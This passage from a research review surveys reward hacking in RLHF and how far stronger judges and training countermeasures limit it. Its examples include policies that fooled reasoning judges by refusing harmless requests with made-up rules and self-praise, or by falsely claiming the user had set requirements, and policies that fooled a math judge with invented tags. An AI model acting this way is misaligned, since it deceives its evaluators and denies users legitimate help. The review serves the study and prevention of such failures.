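The researchers recorded the rubric grade and the bonus for the planted bias separately, so they could date the start of reward hacking. They looked for the first step at which the gap between the full reward and the rubric grade passed a threshold and the feature also appeared in a certain share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. They also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers. A ratio of 1 means it was equally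 common in both, and a lower ratio means it was more common in poor answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Start of reward hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health questions | step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health questions | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | step 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Following instructions | step 301 | 0.86 |
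| Self-praise | Health questions | step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | step 478 | 0.53 |

The researchers call the ease of finding a bias its discoverability, and they conclude that policies find a bias sooner when it is more closely associated with good answers. Within each task, the order in the table fits this conclusion exactly, but there are only six runs, and even the highest ratio is barely above 1. Self-praise differs most clearly from the other features. It appeared mostly in poor answers and took over 450 steps to spread. The timing for the fixed format is also uncertain, since other thresholds put it as late as step 443.

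The researchers define exploitability as how fast the behavior grows once the policy has found it. In five of the six runs, the feature became much more common within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Results with different bonus sizes support the distinction between finding a bias and exploiting it. When the bonus for particular words in health answers was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, the behavior started at step 70 instead of step 133. The fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, regardless of the bonus size.

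Blessings in instruction-following and the fixed format in health answers were the only two combinations that did not lead to reward hacking. The researchers think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in the available time.

### Frequency and association

Lyu and colleagues explain how soon policies find a flaw by how often it earns rewards, and Wang and colleagues by how closely it is associated with good work. The two explanations are compatible, because each group's experiments held fixed much of what the other's varied. In Wang and colleagues' CHERRL experiments, every detected feature earned the same bonus, so differences in the judge's acceptance could not explain why policies found some biases sooner. Lyu and colleagues did not count an answer as a pattern if it contained real mathematical work, so no pattern could benefit from accompanying good work.

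A feature associated with good answers can spread along with them before its own reward has much effect. Suppose half of all answers are good, and 10% of good answers and 5% of poor ones end with a blessing. Blessings then appear in 7.5% of answers. If training raises the share of good answers to 80%, blessings appear in 9% of all answers, even if the reward model gives them no bonus. If it does give them a bonus, there are now more blessings to reward. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the association has increased the policy's rate of producing the pattern, which increases the exposure.

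Egashira and colleagues' results support this combined explanation, since both a pattern's initial frequency and its association with correct answers affected the outcome. The two CHERRL settings without hacking also fit it, if those features were as rare as the researchers believe. However, Wang and colleagues did not compare when hacking began with how common each feature was initially, so some of the effect they attribute to association may come from frequency.

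The training procedure also affects when cheating takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. They found that sampling more answers per problem or starting with easy problems could make cheating take over earlier, but a higher initial rate of cheating did not always do so.

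## What stronger reward models change and what they leave

A policy could not exploit a reward model that made no mistakes, so it is reasonable to hope that one with fewer mistakes will leave less to exploit. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, hypothesizes that weak reward models let training amplify superficial features, and that strong ones should suppress such shortcuts because they follow human preferences more consistently. Developers can strengthen a reward model or an LLM judge by making it larger, training it better, or having it reason in writing before scoring.

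Earlier results on stronger reward models are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxy models, but Huang and colleagues' mathematics judge became easier to exploit as it became more accurate. A stronger evaluator may also reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

### Larger judges

Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared judges of different sizes on school mathematics problems. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The judge was given each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. It had to answer immediately whether the solution was right, and the reward depended on the probability it assigned to "yes".

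The table shows results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training. For each judge, Wang set a threshold that 80% of correct answers passed before training, and counted a wrong answer as accepted if it passed the same threshold.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Test problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
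| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family of models, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, did less damage, and took longer for the policy to exploit. The false-positive rate rose 30% of the way from its initial value to 100% in about 14 steps with the smallest Qwen judge and about 49 with the largest. But size did not make up for differences between families, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting slightly more wrong answers than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

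The wrong answers that the judges accepted were typically fluent solutions with a mistake. In one that the largest Qwen judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Even this judge did little to improve the policies. Average accuracy on the test problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of judge and policy. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained only 2.2, which could be chance, so its lack of progress under the judges is little evidence of their quality. For the larger policy, however, the best judge prevented a decline but did not produce the gain that came from rewarding correct answers.

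### Judges that reason before they grade

Those judges gave verdicts without written reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu, Yue Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned much smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these grades, so every judge in the main experiment was trained to imitate the same gold judge.

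The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output only a grade. The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion. They first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its grades, a step called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

1 − (judge's grade − gold judge's grade)² / 81

A grade off by 1 earned 0.99, and a grade off by 5 earned 0.69. This second stage mainly trained the judges to stop producing malformed output.

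Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge periodically graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum grade of 9 from their own judge while their grades from the gold judge declined. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and raised the peak gold grade before it, but even the largest did not prevent it. None of the four KL penalty strengths the researchers tried prevented it either.

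They next gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the rubrics raised the original Qwen3-14B's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9. They raised the fine-tuned version's agreement less, from 87.8 to 89.7. The policies trained with the rubrics still hacked the judge in much the same way.

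The distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's grades for the policies trained against them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The table compares these judges with others from the study.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's grades for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell late in training |
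| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | stayed low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

Agreement with the gold judge does not explain these outcomes. The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge most and still failed, while the distilled 4B judge agreed with it less than either 14B judge.

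The researchers found the explanation when they read the outputs. The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the distilled 4B judge had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay on habits that lead to success. It justified its refusals with made-up rules and praised its own responses, a strategy the researchers found throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The judges already had instructions to treat text crafted to win a high grade as very poor, and adding warnings about this pattern did not stop the gold judge from rewarding it.

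A likely reason is that the distilled judges had copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited a distilled judge also exploited the gold judge. The judges trained without distillation fit this explanation, because they learned from the gold judge's grades but not its reasoning, and the policies trained with them exploited only those judges.

The outputs also fooled a second judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama policy's responses to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. With that score, a small model that refused to write ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, two of the leading models of 2025. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored 39%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

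In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared pairs of answers instead of grading them one at a time. The Llama policy trained with this judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It too had learned to deceive the judge, partly by falsely claiming that the user had set requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these requirements as real and marked the competing answer down for missing them.

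Training with a judge that reasoned longer gave better results by the gold judge's standard. Liu and colleagues distilled three versions of the 8B judge, whose reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained with the briefest version hacked more severely than those trained with the middle one, and policies trained with the longest version received the highest grades from the gold judge. Since those top grades went to the made-up refusals, this comparison cannot show that longer reasoning produced better answers.

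The 1.7B judges provide cleaner evidence that reasoning helps. The gold judge's scores declined for all policies trained with them, but policies trained with the reasoning version peaked higher and declined less.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of comparisons with known answers. But in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that reward models of moderate accuracy produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different stages of training. The result held on all three tasks. The researchers suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

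The result is weak evidence for a general paradox, because the study covered only one dataset and one reward-model architecture. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% on relevance, 64% to 77% on factuality and 44% to 70% on completeness, so even the best were far from perfect. Chen and colleagues measured the policies' quality with other reward models, whose accuracy was 70%, 78% and 71%, one percentage point above the best tested model on each measure.

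In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain more precisely how accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders answers, but training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.75 and 0.25, and another scores them 0.505 and 0.495. Both have perfect accuracy, but the second model pushes the policy toward the good answer 50 times more weakly.

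The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the gold reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times longer. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one excellent answer far above all the others. With 1,000 possible answers, it could misrank every pair that doesn't include the excellent answer, for an accuracy of 0.2%, and still steer the policy to that answer.

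The researchers tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the gold standard. One reward model ranked every pair as the gold standard did, but the researchers had compressed its scores to give it low variance. Training against it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training against one imperfect reward model raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

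After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's own outputs at −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

These results concern the speed of improvement more than the final outcome. Razin and colleagues found that with long enough training against an imperfect reward model, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. They say accurate reward models are usually less susceptible to reward hacking. High variance can also do harm. Of four public reward models they tested with several policies, the least accurate had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in gold reward.

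The best reward model can also depend on the policy, because a reward model's scores may distinguish clearly between one policy's answers but barely between another's. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-16 sampling.

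The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models. Low scores predicted poor results to some extent, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

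Best-of-n is easier to predict because it depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for it.

Accuracy also doesn't show why a judge makes its choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a larger model built specifically for judging. Their scores were within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

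Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check the judges' explanations against reference explanations. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound explanations, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two answers, but only because it has bullet points. Bullet points and sympathy may often occur together in ordinary test pairs, but a policy can learn to supply the bullet points without the sympathy.

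The researchers therefore propose a stricter score, which counts a choice only if the explanation is also sound:

stricter score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices with unsound explanations)

On HelpSteer3, this gives 74.7% × 0.41 = 30.6% for RRM-32B and 74.1% × 0.60 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges used in training, the stricter score correlated with the policies' later performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. These correlations come from a small number of judges, and a written explanation may not show what determined a choice.

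Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give sound explanations. With a 14B judge trained this way, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the judge was rewarded only for correct choices. All the improvement came from three conversation benchmarks that language models grade. On the other five, which have fixed answers or automatic checks, the policy scored slightly lower than before training. One of the three was Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 had rated refusals very highly, so human ratings would be needed to confirm the gain.

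*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar divergence in creative writing, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that answered without reasoning, larger ones produced policies that a gold judge rated higher. The effect of size was less regular for reasoning judges. The study also found that training a judge too much for accuracy on fixed comparisons can make it less useful as a reward.

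### Why the problem may persist

Any evaluator has finite training data and parameters, but it might have to score a practically unlimited range of texts, and it will score some of them too high. Karpathy therefore doubts that retraining the evaluator can ever remove all such errors. Training the language model then reinforces whatever scores well, including the texts scored too high.

Making the errors rarer gives little protection if training runs to completion. As shown earlier, a flawed output with starting probability p comes to dominate the model's outputs once the reward model overscores it by more than β · log(1/p). If a better evaluator makes the flaw a thousand times rarer, this threshold rises by only 6.9β, or 0.69 points when β = 0.1.

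But a policy samples only a limited number of outputs during training, so if a flaw is rare enough, the policy may never produce it. The argument from finite evaluators shows that exploitable errors exist, but not that a given policy will find one.

Some verifiers with a narrow task did go through training without being exploited. Huang and colleagues' policy never exploited xVerify, which only compared final answers, and none of Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited a judge unless the researchers had first taught the policies the bad patterns. Lyu and colleagues also calculate that a pattern absent from 4,000 sampled answers has an exposure of at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited a pattern in their main runs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a flaw that policies did not exploit because it worked only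 half the time.

These runs lasted at most a few hundred steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, refusals began to earn higher rewards only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a model that shows no exploitation in a short run may still exploit the reward model in a longer one.

The kind of error an evaluator makes also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) started with a program that checked answers exactly, made several weaker versions of it, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each. Training against one version that was too generous reduced the true reward in every repeated run, and another generous version, built differently, did more damage. A developer might therefore do better with a stricter evaluator than with a more accurate one, as long as the stricter one still accepts enough good answers for the policy to learn from.

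Two evaluators with the same false-positive rate can carry different risks of reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held this rate constant and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer that the evaluator accepted. This sharing could either suppress or amplify reward hacking.

Policies improve along with evaluators, so a better judge may gain no lasting advantage if a stronger policy finds more errors. The evidence for this is mixed. Wang found that the larger of two policies fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge slightly later than the smaller one did, and the 7-billion-parameter judge at about the same time. Both policies were weak and smaller than most of the judges. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger policies hacked less among models that process images as well as text. The lowest hacking rate, 11.9%, came from a 32-billion-parameter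 policy with a reward that took the correct answer into account.

Errors inherited from the raters are harder to deal with, because an evaluator that imitates its raters more closely also reproduces more of their shared mistakes. Liu and colleagues' distilled judges apparently reproduced the mistakes of gpt-oss-120b in this way. Where a correct answer is available, the evaluator can use it instead of opinion.

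A developer may not need a judge that stays reliable however long training runs. If a larger judge delays the decline in the policy's quality and raises its peak, the developer can stop early and keep a better policy than a weaker judge would have produced. But the developer has to know when to stop. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checkers, proves that a developer cannot tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong, because the prompts, outputs and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

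A stronger judge can supply the missing information only if the policy has not learned to exploit that judge too. With the distilled reasoning judges, a developer relying on the gold judge's grades would have kept training, even though reading a few of the policy's refusals would have shown that training should stop.

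## Countermeasures during training and their limits

A developer training against an imperfect evaluator can constrain the policy so that it is less likely to produce outputs the evaluator overrates. The developer can also improve the evaluator by correcting its scores or giving it information it lacks.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The most common limit on the policy is the KL penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how strong it has to be. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against much smaller reward models and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. To imitate disagreement between labelers, they reversed a quarter of the training labels. With a single small reward model, overoptimization disappeared only at a penalty weight of β = 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold-standard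 reward. The penalty depends only on how unlikely an output was under the reference model, so if it is strong enough to block text that the reward model overrates, it also blocks better text.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Dropping the penalty is riskier when a reward model or an LLM judge scores the answer, because either has more errors to exploit than a fixed rule.

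Early stopping requires no extra computation during training, and Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. But the proxy reward doesn't show when to stop.

### When a KL penalty fails completely

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is a familiar example, since some people are thousands of times richer than average. Height is light-tailed, and nobody is even twice the average height.

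In an example with invented numbers, ordinary answers score 0 on average, and a few worthless answers score far too high. The reference model produces an answer overrated by s points with probability 1/s² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−s) in the light-tailed case. The table shows the KL divergence of a policy that writes such answers just often enough to raise its average reward by 10.

| Points by which the answer is overrated | Share of the policy's answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
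|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can earn the same extra reward for almost no penalty by producing answers with more extreme errors less often. Nearly all of its answers are still those the reference model would give, so their quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed, the same gain always requires about 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a policy trained to the optimum under a weak enough penalty can reach any level of quality, provided that quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit.

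The theorem shows that these bad policies exist, but training may not find them, since a policy would probably never sample an answer with a probability of one in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues also say the result depends on how training unfolds, but they expect trouble when developers hold the KL divergence to a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments.

The researchers tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on random token strings were harder to classify. They then searched directly for strings with very high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats, yet its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

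Current reward models may therefore not have this problem. But the reassuring theorem also assumes that errors are independent of quality, and the researchers think real errors are not. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A reward with a maximum rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it does not prevent ordinary reward hacking. For example, the policies that learned to refuse harmless requests were rewarded for it with grades that could not exceed 9.

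### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues let the policy move far from the reference model but steer it away from places where a small change would sharply lower the reward. They argue that reward hacking often exploits these places. For example, a judge may give a wrong answer a high score only when it has one particular format, so a slight change to the answer makes the score collapse. A good answer should still score well after a slight rewording.

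Their method, gradient regularization, uses the gradient of the reward, which is the direction in which a change to the policy's weights raises the reward fastest. A large gradient means that small changes to the weights have a large effect. The policy trains to raise

average reward − γ · (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the restriction. To estimate the effect of the second term, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again.

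The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and response, and graded correctness from 1 to 5. Without any restriction, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's grades rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The gradient grew when the hacking began.

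The table shows final accuracy on the test problems. Before training, the smaller policy solved 3.0% and the larger one 37.5%.

| Policy and source of reward | No restriction | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, LLM judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, LLM judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B, fixed rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, fixed rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

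Unrestricted training against the judge almost destroyed the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularization prevented this and outperformed the KL penalty in every row, but training with the judge still produced worse policies than training with the rule. Only the smaller policy's figures are averages of several runs.

Gradient regularization also helped with learned reward models. Ackermann and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences, then used GPT-4.1-Nano to compare the policies' answers with reference answers. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons when trained with no restriction, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization.

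A related technique, the reference reset, keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current policy. On Reddit summaries, it raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, scored by a gold reward model. In theory, the optimal policy after i resets is the same as with a single penalty of weight β/i, yet lowering β alone did not produce the same gain. The researchers think the long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions. But for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, resets made no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

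The theory behind gradient regularization fits language models only loosely. The proof assumes that outputs vary continuously and that the true reward changes little between similar outputs, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a learned reward may be flat in regions where it is wrong. The method could then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this, but a preference for long answers might create such a region, since many padded answers would score well.

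### Detecting unusual outputs

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for signs of reward hacking inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into numbers and calculates the score from those. Training favors numbers that predict people's choices and penalizes any other information the numbers carry about the text, which should remove features irrelevant to preference.

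The researchers compared these numbers for answers written before and after reinforcement learning. The trained policy's normal answers stayed close to the original model's answers, but those that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from the original model's. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets.

Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. If ordinary answers typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a shift of 5 units is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. They reduce the reward by a penalty based on this distance. Unlike a KL penalty, this one lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the compressed representation stays in the usual range. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with InfoRM did better than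 those trained with a standard reward model, and adding the penalty improved the results further.

Developers can also use the distance to decide when to stop training. The researchers flag an answer if they would expect fewer than 1% of ordinary answers to lie as far out, and they track the share of flagged answers during training. A rising share suggests that reward hacking is getting worse, and the check needs no gold reward.

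However, an outlier is only an unusual answer. A policy might produce outliers because its answers have become much better, or exploit the reward model without producing any by overusing a familiar shortcut, such as copying sentences. The evidence also depends on GPT-4's ability to recognize reward hacking, and policies have since learned to fool stronger models.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

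The most direct countermeasure is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues compared this "online" method with "offline" collection before training, using 60,000 comparisons for each method. The online policy's summaries beat the offline policy's on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) The offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

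This is modest evidence for online collection, because results varied between training runs and repeating them with human labelers was expensive. The online policy also scored about 3 ROUGE points higher on news, but the researchers say the gap may be largely noise. In the same votes, the policy trained on 60,000 online comparisons lost to one trained on 30,000 for 60% of Reddit posts.

Online collection was also difficult because the researchers had to gather labels, retrain the reward model and train the policy at the same time. A bug in any part could break the whole process, and they often had to switch to offline training to find it. Fresh comparisons did not stop the online policies from copying sentences, because the labelers rewarded copying.

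### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Ensembles help if the models make different mistakes, because a policy then has to exploit several models at once.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree about which answer is best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. On Reddit summaries, models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers,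 they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

Training a policy against one of the reward models made the reward models disagree more. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more closely, including when they overrated an answer. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this weakens Bai and colleagues' check with a second reward model, since both reward models in that check started from models pretrained on the same data.

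Averaging the scores is the simplest way to combine them, but one large error can dominate the mean. Suppose five reward models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 compared with 1.5. The second ranks higher under more cautious rules. Its lowest score is 1.5, compared with 1 for the first, and its mean minus half the variance is 1.5, compared with 0.

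Taking the lowest score from several reward models makes sense only if their scores share a zero point, and the pairwise loss doesn't set one. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with five reward models and best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimization. With a quarter of the labels reversed, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over the average single reward model, although the plain mean still led to overoptimization. In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong.

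The Google study, which used human preferences, was less encouraging. Its ensembles did improve results. When the best reward-model size chose among summaries, an ensemble from different pretraining runs won 90% of comparisons with the original model's summaries. An ensemble from one pretraining run won 87.3%, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. But several kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members had the same weakness:

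- *Lists.* About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists. After training, the share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- *Length and copying.* Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the post.
- *Missing numbers.* Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out figures, which reduced the risk of getting them wrong.

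Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty about close decisions well, but not about text far from the training data, where all the members can err in the same direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score converges to the best policy for the members' average reward. That policy is right only if the members' errors cancel out, which they don't when the members share a bias.

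This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold reward model and reversed some at random, so the labels contained no systematic human bias that every ensemble member could learn.

### Lowering scores that the data do not support

An ensemble reduces scores where its members disagree. A pessimistic reward model is a single model trained to give low scores to answers unless the comparisons support high ones. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and then fine-tune it to lower

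(its average score for the best-of-n answers it selects) − (its average score for reference answers) + w · (its loss on the human comparisons)

The first two terms push down the scores of whatever answers the reward model currently ranks highest. Lowering a score that was high only because of an error barely increases the loss, while lowering one that human comparisons support increases it more, and the weight w determines how much this increase counts. The reward model then selects new answers and the process repeats, without anyone having to supply new comparisons.

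On Reddit summaries, the share of best-of-n selections that beat the human-written summary rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained against the pessimistic reward model using PPO with no KL penalty moved far from its starting point but still generally matched or beat DPO and two related methods. A large KL divergence is therefore not always a sign of reward hacking.

Pessimism risks penalizing good answers because they are unfamiliar. If w is too small, the reward model will underrate these answers along with bad ones, and the policy will never learn to write them. The theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose behavior the training data represent. Shared bias also remains a problem, because the method keeps any high score that the human comparisons support.

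### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

A developer can also look for a reward model's mistakes before a policy finds them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide the search. One language model, trained on the human preferences, writes answers that should be good, while the search favors wording that the reward model scores low. A second model, trained on reversed preferences, writes answers that should be bad, while the search favors wording that the reward model scores high.

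The researchers do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, since earlier work suggests these pairs influence it most. They keep only the new answers that the reward model misranks, add them to the data with the correct ranking, and train a new reward model from scratch.

REFORM was tested with reward models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on two datasets about harmful content. The robustness tests altered answers by padding them, repeating or capitalizing harmful words, or misspelling them. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones and remained as accurate on unaltered answers. Policies trained with them kept the quality and variety of their answers.

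Pathmanathan and Huang do not present REFORM as a universal solution. No person checked the new labels, which rest on the assumption that the first language model's answers are good and the second's are bad. In checks using Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, most answers did fit their intended category. The search covers only variations on existing training pairs. Karpathy's objection to retraining a judge also applies, because the new reward model will have other errors that a policy might exploit.

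### Debate training

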